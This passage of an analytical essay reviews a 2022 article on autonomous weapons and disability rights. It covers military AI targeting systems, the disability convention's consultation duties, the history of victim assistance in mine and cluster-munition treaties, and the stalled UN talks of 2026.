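Governments that called treaty negotiations premature argued that nobody yet knew the weapons' consequences. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues reply that the consequences can be deduced from remote warfare, in which a state intervenes from a distance with few troops on the ground. They draw on a study of Yemen by Baraa Shiban and Camilla Molyneux. Survivors described constant fear of drones, and frustration and apathy that had driven some people to suicide. Mothers said that their young children had insomnia, anxiety and depression. Some children stopped going to school, and women reported more miscarriages, which they attributed to stress.

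This is good evidence that living under drones damages mental health, but it provides little information about autonomy. The authors concede that they cannot know whether the weapons were fully autonomous, and a family under a drone cannot tell whether a person or a program will pick the target. Shiban and Molyneux also did not record disability. The authors assume rather than show that the effects on persons with disabilities were at least as bad, which is plausible because war also destroys the services they rely on.

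American "signature strikes" are a better precedent for the targeting itself. In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, the disarmament campaigner Acheson (2025) describes drone attacks on people whose behaviour fitted a pattern, carried out without substantial intelligence about who they were. The pattern worked much like a target profile, except that people applied it. Acheson warns that software could now contain such patterns, but gives no evidence about how the strikes affected persons with disabilities.

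The United States called negotiations premature, yet it argued in its 2018 working paper that automation could benefit civilians. The authors do not point out that this weakens the objection, since governments that can predict the benefits know enough to start negotiating about the risks.

### What armies use now

The objection is also dated. In 2022 the authors could say that nobody had used autonomous weapons on a large scale, but that is less certain today. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists several autonomous weapons with AI in their critical functions, including Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Zala Lancet. It also lists the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which forces allied with Libya's then government reportedly used. The report of its use in Libya dates from 2021, before the article came out.

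The list does not show how often any of these weapons has attacked a target that no person chose. Much of the AI in the war in Ukraine helps recognise targets or guide weapons. If a pilot picks out a lorry and software only steers the drone into it, the drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here.

Decision-support systems are much more widely used. In the American-led campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's language model Claude built in, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Senior officials credited AI with much of the campaign's speed and scale, while some critics blamed over-reliance on it for targeting errors and civilian deaths. In a 2025 exercise in Estonia, British forces tested ASGARD, a prototype meant to cut the time between finding and striking a target from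 hours or days to minutes.

Speed matters to the argument about disability because reviewers need time to notice that a suspicious movement has an innocent explanation. In Gaza, officers reviewing Lavender's recommendations often confirmed only that the target was male, according to a +972 Magazine investigation cited by Human Rights Watch. That check would not have told them whether he was deaf or used a wheelchair.

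A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover these systems. Human Rights Watch has therefore asked states for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions, in addition to its earlier call for a treaty.

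## What the disability convention and victim assistance add

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues base their demand for a place in the treaty talks on law as well as on predictions about harm. They cite Article 4(3) of the CRPD, which requires states to "closely consult with and actively involve" persons with disabilities through their representative organisations. People injured by mines and cluster munitions also set a precedent by helping to shape the treaties on those weapons.

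### What the CRPD requires

Article 4(3) applies both when a government implements the convention and when it makes other decisions on issues relating to persons with disabilities. Article 11 obliges states to take "all necessary measures" to keep persons with disabilities safe during wars, humanitarian emergencies and natural disasters. According to *From invisibility to positive legal protection*, early drafts of the convention contained almost nothing about war, and disabled people's organisations pressed for its inclusion. Landmine survivors were among those who argued for the article, so the link between disarmament and disability rights is older than the debate about AI.

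Both articles bind the states that have joined the convention. Nearly all states have, including Russia. The United States signed it in 2009 but has never ratified it.

Neither article mentions weapons talks. The case for applying Article 4(3) is that a decision about a weapon that particularly endangers persons with disabilities is a decision about them. A sceptical government could answer that rules on weapons concern everybody. The authors could reply that barriers to escape, aid and justice already put persons with disabilities at greater risk, whether or not software would misread them more often. That reasoning would extend to artillery and most other weapons. The authors would probably accept this, because they think the experience of persons with disabilities is relevant to every topic.

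The duty to consult falls on each government, not on the CCW as a body, so a state could arguably comply by consulting disability organisations at home and then sending its usual diplomats to Geneva. The authors also looked for national consultations on autonomous weapons and found no evidence that any had included such organisations, which may be their stronger legal complaint.

Article 11 gained a clearer connection to disarmament in October 2026, when the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the expert body that monitors the convention, released General Comment No. 9. According to extracts in Disability Rights and Disarmament Initiative's *News and Developments* (2026), the committee wants states to incorporate the convention into how they implement, review and report on all disarmament treaties. Its examples include landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, but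 not autonomous weapons. The list is open-ended, but the passage is about existing treaties. Another recommendation, on protecting persons with disabilities in international processes such as "humanitarian disarmament", fits a treaty negotiation better.

The initiative, which Howard and Bernasky run, calls this "authoritative confirmation" of its view. General comments carry weight as interpretation but do not bind states. Even on a generous reading, Article 11 only requires governments to consider persons with disabilities when they make decisions about weapons, not to support a ban.

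### How victim assistance grew

Victim assistance is the medical, psychological, social and economic support that disarmament treaties require for people harmed by a weapon. *The origins and influence of victim assistance* (Docherty and Sanders-Zakre, 2023) traces its development through two weapons treaties and the CRPD.

| Treaty | Who must act | What they must provide | Duty to consult those affected |
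|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | States "in a position to do so" | Care, rehabilitation, and social and economic reintegration | None in the text |
| CRPD (2006) | Every state party | Equal rights for all persons with disabilities, including health, education and work | Yes |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Every party with victims on its territory, with help from parties able to give it | Medical care, rehabilitation, psychological support, and social and economic inclusion | Yes |

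The Mine Ban Treaty nearly had no provision on victim assistance. Two American landmine survivors, Jerry White and Kenneth Rutherford, founded the Landmine Survivors Network in 1996, partly because they did not want other campaigners to treat survivors as "poster children". The draft treaty that states discussed in Brussels in June 1997 left out victim assistance. The network and other organisations protested, and South Africa and the ICRC backed them by the end of the meeting. They won a clause, but it let governments say they were in no position to help.

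In 2004 the treaty's members adopted an action plan that added psychological care and promised services to all persons with disabilities, whatever the cause of their disability. The plan was not legally binding. The CRPD then introduced a different approach, treating persons with disabilities as people with rights rather than objects of charity. Landmine survivors also worked on the CRPD and pressed for its reference to peer support, meaning help from others with similar experience.

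States began negotiating the cluster munitions treaty two months after they adopted the CRPD, and many of the same people took part. Article 5 of the treaty requires affected states to draw up a national plan with a budget and a timetable, and repeats the CRPD's wording on consultation almost exactly. It also forbids states to favour cluster munition victims over people whose injuries have other causes, and allows differences in treatment only on the basis of need. The treaty's definition of a victim includes people who suffered economic loss or social exclusion.

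Survivors had far more access to these talks than to most arms negotiations, and civil society representatives had nearly the same speaking rights as states. The survivors who campaigned included Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian deminer who had lost all his limbs, and Soraj Ghulam Habib, an Afghan boy whose doctors had at first advised his father not to try to save him. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues quote John Borrie, the historian of the process, who wrote that survivors made a strong impression even on the "most hardened and cynical delegates".

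The Nobel Women's Initiative credits Muñoz with contributing to the treaty's provisions for victims, but doesn't say which wording she proposed. Docherty and Sanders-Zakre say Rutherford and the Landmine Survivors Network led the civil society campaign's work on the subject, so Muñoz was probably one of many who shaped the text. She later helped develop a Latin American network of survivors, which launched in 2019 and includes her co-author Martínez.

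The claim that survivors changed these treaties is well supported for victim assistance, where the history shows what they asked for and what they got. But much of the evidence comes from participants. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues acknowledge that their list of what survivors did draws on Martínez's experience of both campaigns and Muñoz's of the second. The recent adoption of the CRPD and a group of sympathetic governments also helped, and it is harder to say how much survivors' testimony contributed to the bans themselves.

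### Muñoz's factsheets

In 2013 Muñoz wrote twelve factsheets for Handicap International, with contributions from four of its staff, on how governments could turn these promises into services. Six cover particular services, such as medical care and education, and six cover matters common to all the services, such as gender and data collection.

She recommends what development workers call a twin-track approach. One track gives direct support to survivors and other persons with disabilities, such as help forming groups or planning a career. The other removes barriers in services that everybody uses. A clinic that fits artificial legs should serve a person who lost a leg to diabetes as readily as a mine survivor, and a national jobs programme should be open to both.

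The factsheets measure progress by quality of life, access to services, and laws and policies. Better laws and services count as success only if people's lives measurably improve.

Employment is one example. Muñoz cites a survey of 1,645 survivors in 26 countries in which 74% said their household income was not enough. Suppose a farmer loses a leg and can no longer work his field. Direct support might include help planning a repair business and a grant to start it. Removing barriers might mean persuading the local lender to stop refusing customers with disabilities, and making the training centre accessible. The government would change labour law to ban discrimination. Muñoz recommends following up for at least six months after someone starts a business or a job, and planning with the whole family.

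Her main example is a 42-month project in Laos, run by Handicap International and the national disabled people's association. The project set up a job placement service, worked with employers, and helped people start or expand businesses. Its results included loans for 312 people, technical training for 212 and paid jobs for 66, and 172 employers advertised vacancies through the association.

These figures are incomplete by the factsheets' own standard. They all measure access to services, a category that includes even the number of survivors in work. The factsheets' measures of quality of life include higher household income and whether people still have their jobs a year later, but Muñoz gives no such results for Laos. There is better evidence of results for a project in northern Iraq, which trained 88 paramedics, who then trained 6,000 local first-aiders. The death rate among the injured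 fell from 28.7% to 9.4%.

Governments later adopted a very similar approach. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Guidance on an Integrated Approach to Victim Assistance*, which states developed in 2016, combines specific help for survivors with wider services that must reach them. Handicap International helped to choose its examples, but that does not show that Muñoz's factsheets influenced the guidance. The guidance also said there was little evidence that general programmes reached survivors, so it advised states to keep money set aside for victims until such evidence existed.

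Inclusive assistance would solve a practical problem for any treaty on autonomous weapons. Since people attacked by a drone usually cannot tell how it chose its target, many of the injured would get no help if they first had to prove the weapon was autonomous. Under the rule in the cluster munitions treaty, a survivor's needs would matter more than the cause of the injury. Surprisingly, given Muñoz's career, the 2022 article's closing call for a treaty includes no request for a victim assistance provision.

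### Consulting people before anyone is hurt

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues contrast this history with the talks on autonomous weapons. They write that no organisation of persons with disabilities had made an intervention at the CCW since at least 2019. They count survivors' organisations among those missing.

The authors argue that persons with disabilities have a right to be heard on any subject, and that the case for hearing them is more pressing when a weapon would probably affect them disproportionately. They accept that autonomous weapons had no known survivors to consult, whereas mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons had all injured people before states negotiated bans.

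The reply works for the right to consultation, which does not depend on having been injured, but less well for the precedent. Kapetanović could tell diplomats what a cluster munition had done to him, while no one could give equivalent testimony about a weapon that had hardly been used. Persons with disabilities can instead describe how guards, scanners and software already treat them. A deaf man who has had a gun pointed at him because he did not hear an order knows of a danger that a weapons engineer may not. Survivors of ordinary drone strikes also know what happens to medical care and income afterwards.

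States also do not need to wait for casualties. In 1995 they used the CCW itself to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had deployed them widely. The objection is also getting weaker as more autonomous weapons reach the battlefield.

The authors insist that consultation is "not only a question of 'improving' the data sets". A company that invites wheelchair users to supply more images has already decided to build the weapon and only wants their help making it more accurate. Treaty negotiators can also consider whether anyone should build it. Someone might reasonably refuse to help with the data but still demand a say in the negotiations, especially since more data may not fix the errors.

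Other advocates set different limits. Howard and Bernasky quote Quinn's view that persons with disabilities must be involved in developing, buying and deploying AI for dangerous situations. They also propose that military AI should have to meet a disability rights standard, and that persons with disabilities and their organisations should judge whether it does. That role would give them real power if they could reject a system, but if they could only suggest improvements, armies might use their participation to make a weapon look acceptable.

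Consultation might also produce an answer that Muñoz and her co-authors would dislike. A disability organisation in a country under invasion could decide that it wants autonomous weapons for defence. It would still have the right to take part, but Muñoz and her co-authors write as though participation and a strong treaty would go together.

### Disability at the UN since 2022

Disability has since become a small but regular topic in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Janet Lord of the Harvard Law School Project on Disability delivered the committee's first civil society statement on disability and disarmament in October 2024. A year later she presented *In Our Own Right* (Howard, Bernasky, Bolton et al., 2025), which 45 organisations and 20 individuals endorsed. It asks states to mention disability in existing resolutions and to adopt a new one on the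 subject, but does not discuss autonomous weapons.

Muñoz is not listed among the endorsers of the 2025 statement, but some of her circle are: Stop Killer Robots, the Latin American survivors' network she had helped to develop, and a member of SEHLAC. Howard and Bernasky's June 2026 paper is closer to her argument because it applies the CRPD directly to autonomous weapons and warns that they would encode ableism, but it cites neither her nor the 2022 article. Both the paper and the article rely on Quinn, so the paper is better evidence that others share her view than that she influenced them.

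Howard and Bernasky pointed out that a December 2025 General Assembly resolution on military AI lists gender, race, age and "social aspects" among the possible effects of algorithmic bias, but not disability. They asked states to add it in future.

The 2026 session brought little change. The First Committee adopted 70 resolutions and decisions, and the Disability Rights and Disarmament Initiative counted three that mentioned disability, a record. Those three concerned cluster munitions, women and disarmament, and access to information, and none concerned autonomous weapons. The initiative joined Stop Killer Robots in the same month that it made its third annual statement to the committee. It describes itself as the coalition's third member to focus mainly on disability rights, after one group from Iraq and another from Pakistan. The coalition has hundreds of member organisations, so three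 is a small share, but membership gives disability groups a way to take part in the campaign's work at the CCW.

### Two more years of talks

The draft text from the CCW's expert group is still provisional. The December version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon but leaves open whether the result will be a treaty. In June 2026 the ICRC said the draft offered a good framework for a treaty with two parts. One would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. The other would limit the targets of the remaining weapons, and where, when and for how long armies could use them. The ICRC's outline does not include disability, biased data or victim assistance, though such a short summary could omit a minor clause.

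A treaty on these lines could protect persons with disabilities without naming them. A ban on weapons that target people would prevent attacks on someone whose crutch is misidentified as a rifle. The man in a wheelchair beside a military lorry would still be in danger from weapons that target vehicles, so the limits on when and where those weapons can be used would matter to him, and anyone injured would still need assistance.

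There will be no such treaty for now. The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules, because the United States, Russia and other military powers opposed one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and that states will then decide whether to make it binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

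The result supports the prediction by Díaz Figueroa and colleagues that the CCW would not produce a treaty soon, and strengthens their case for negotiating elsewhere. Seven states had proposed immediate negotiations on binding rules. Four of them, Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, had belonged to the core group behind the cluster munitions treaty, which states negotiated outside the CCW. Negotiating outside it again would stop the United States or Russia from vetoing the text, but neither would be likely to join.

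But persons with disabilities would not have to wait for a new forum. States negotiated the CRPD within the UN and, on New Zealand's proposal, gave representatives of disability organisations twelve seats in the working group that wrote the first draft.
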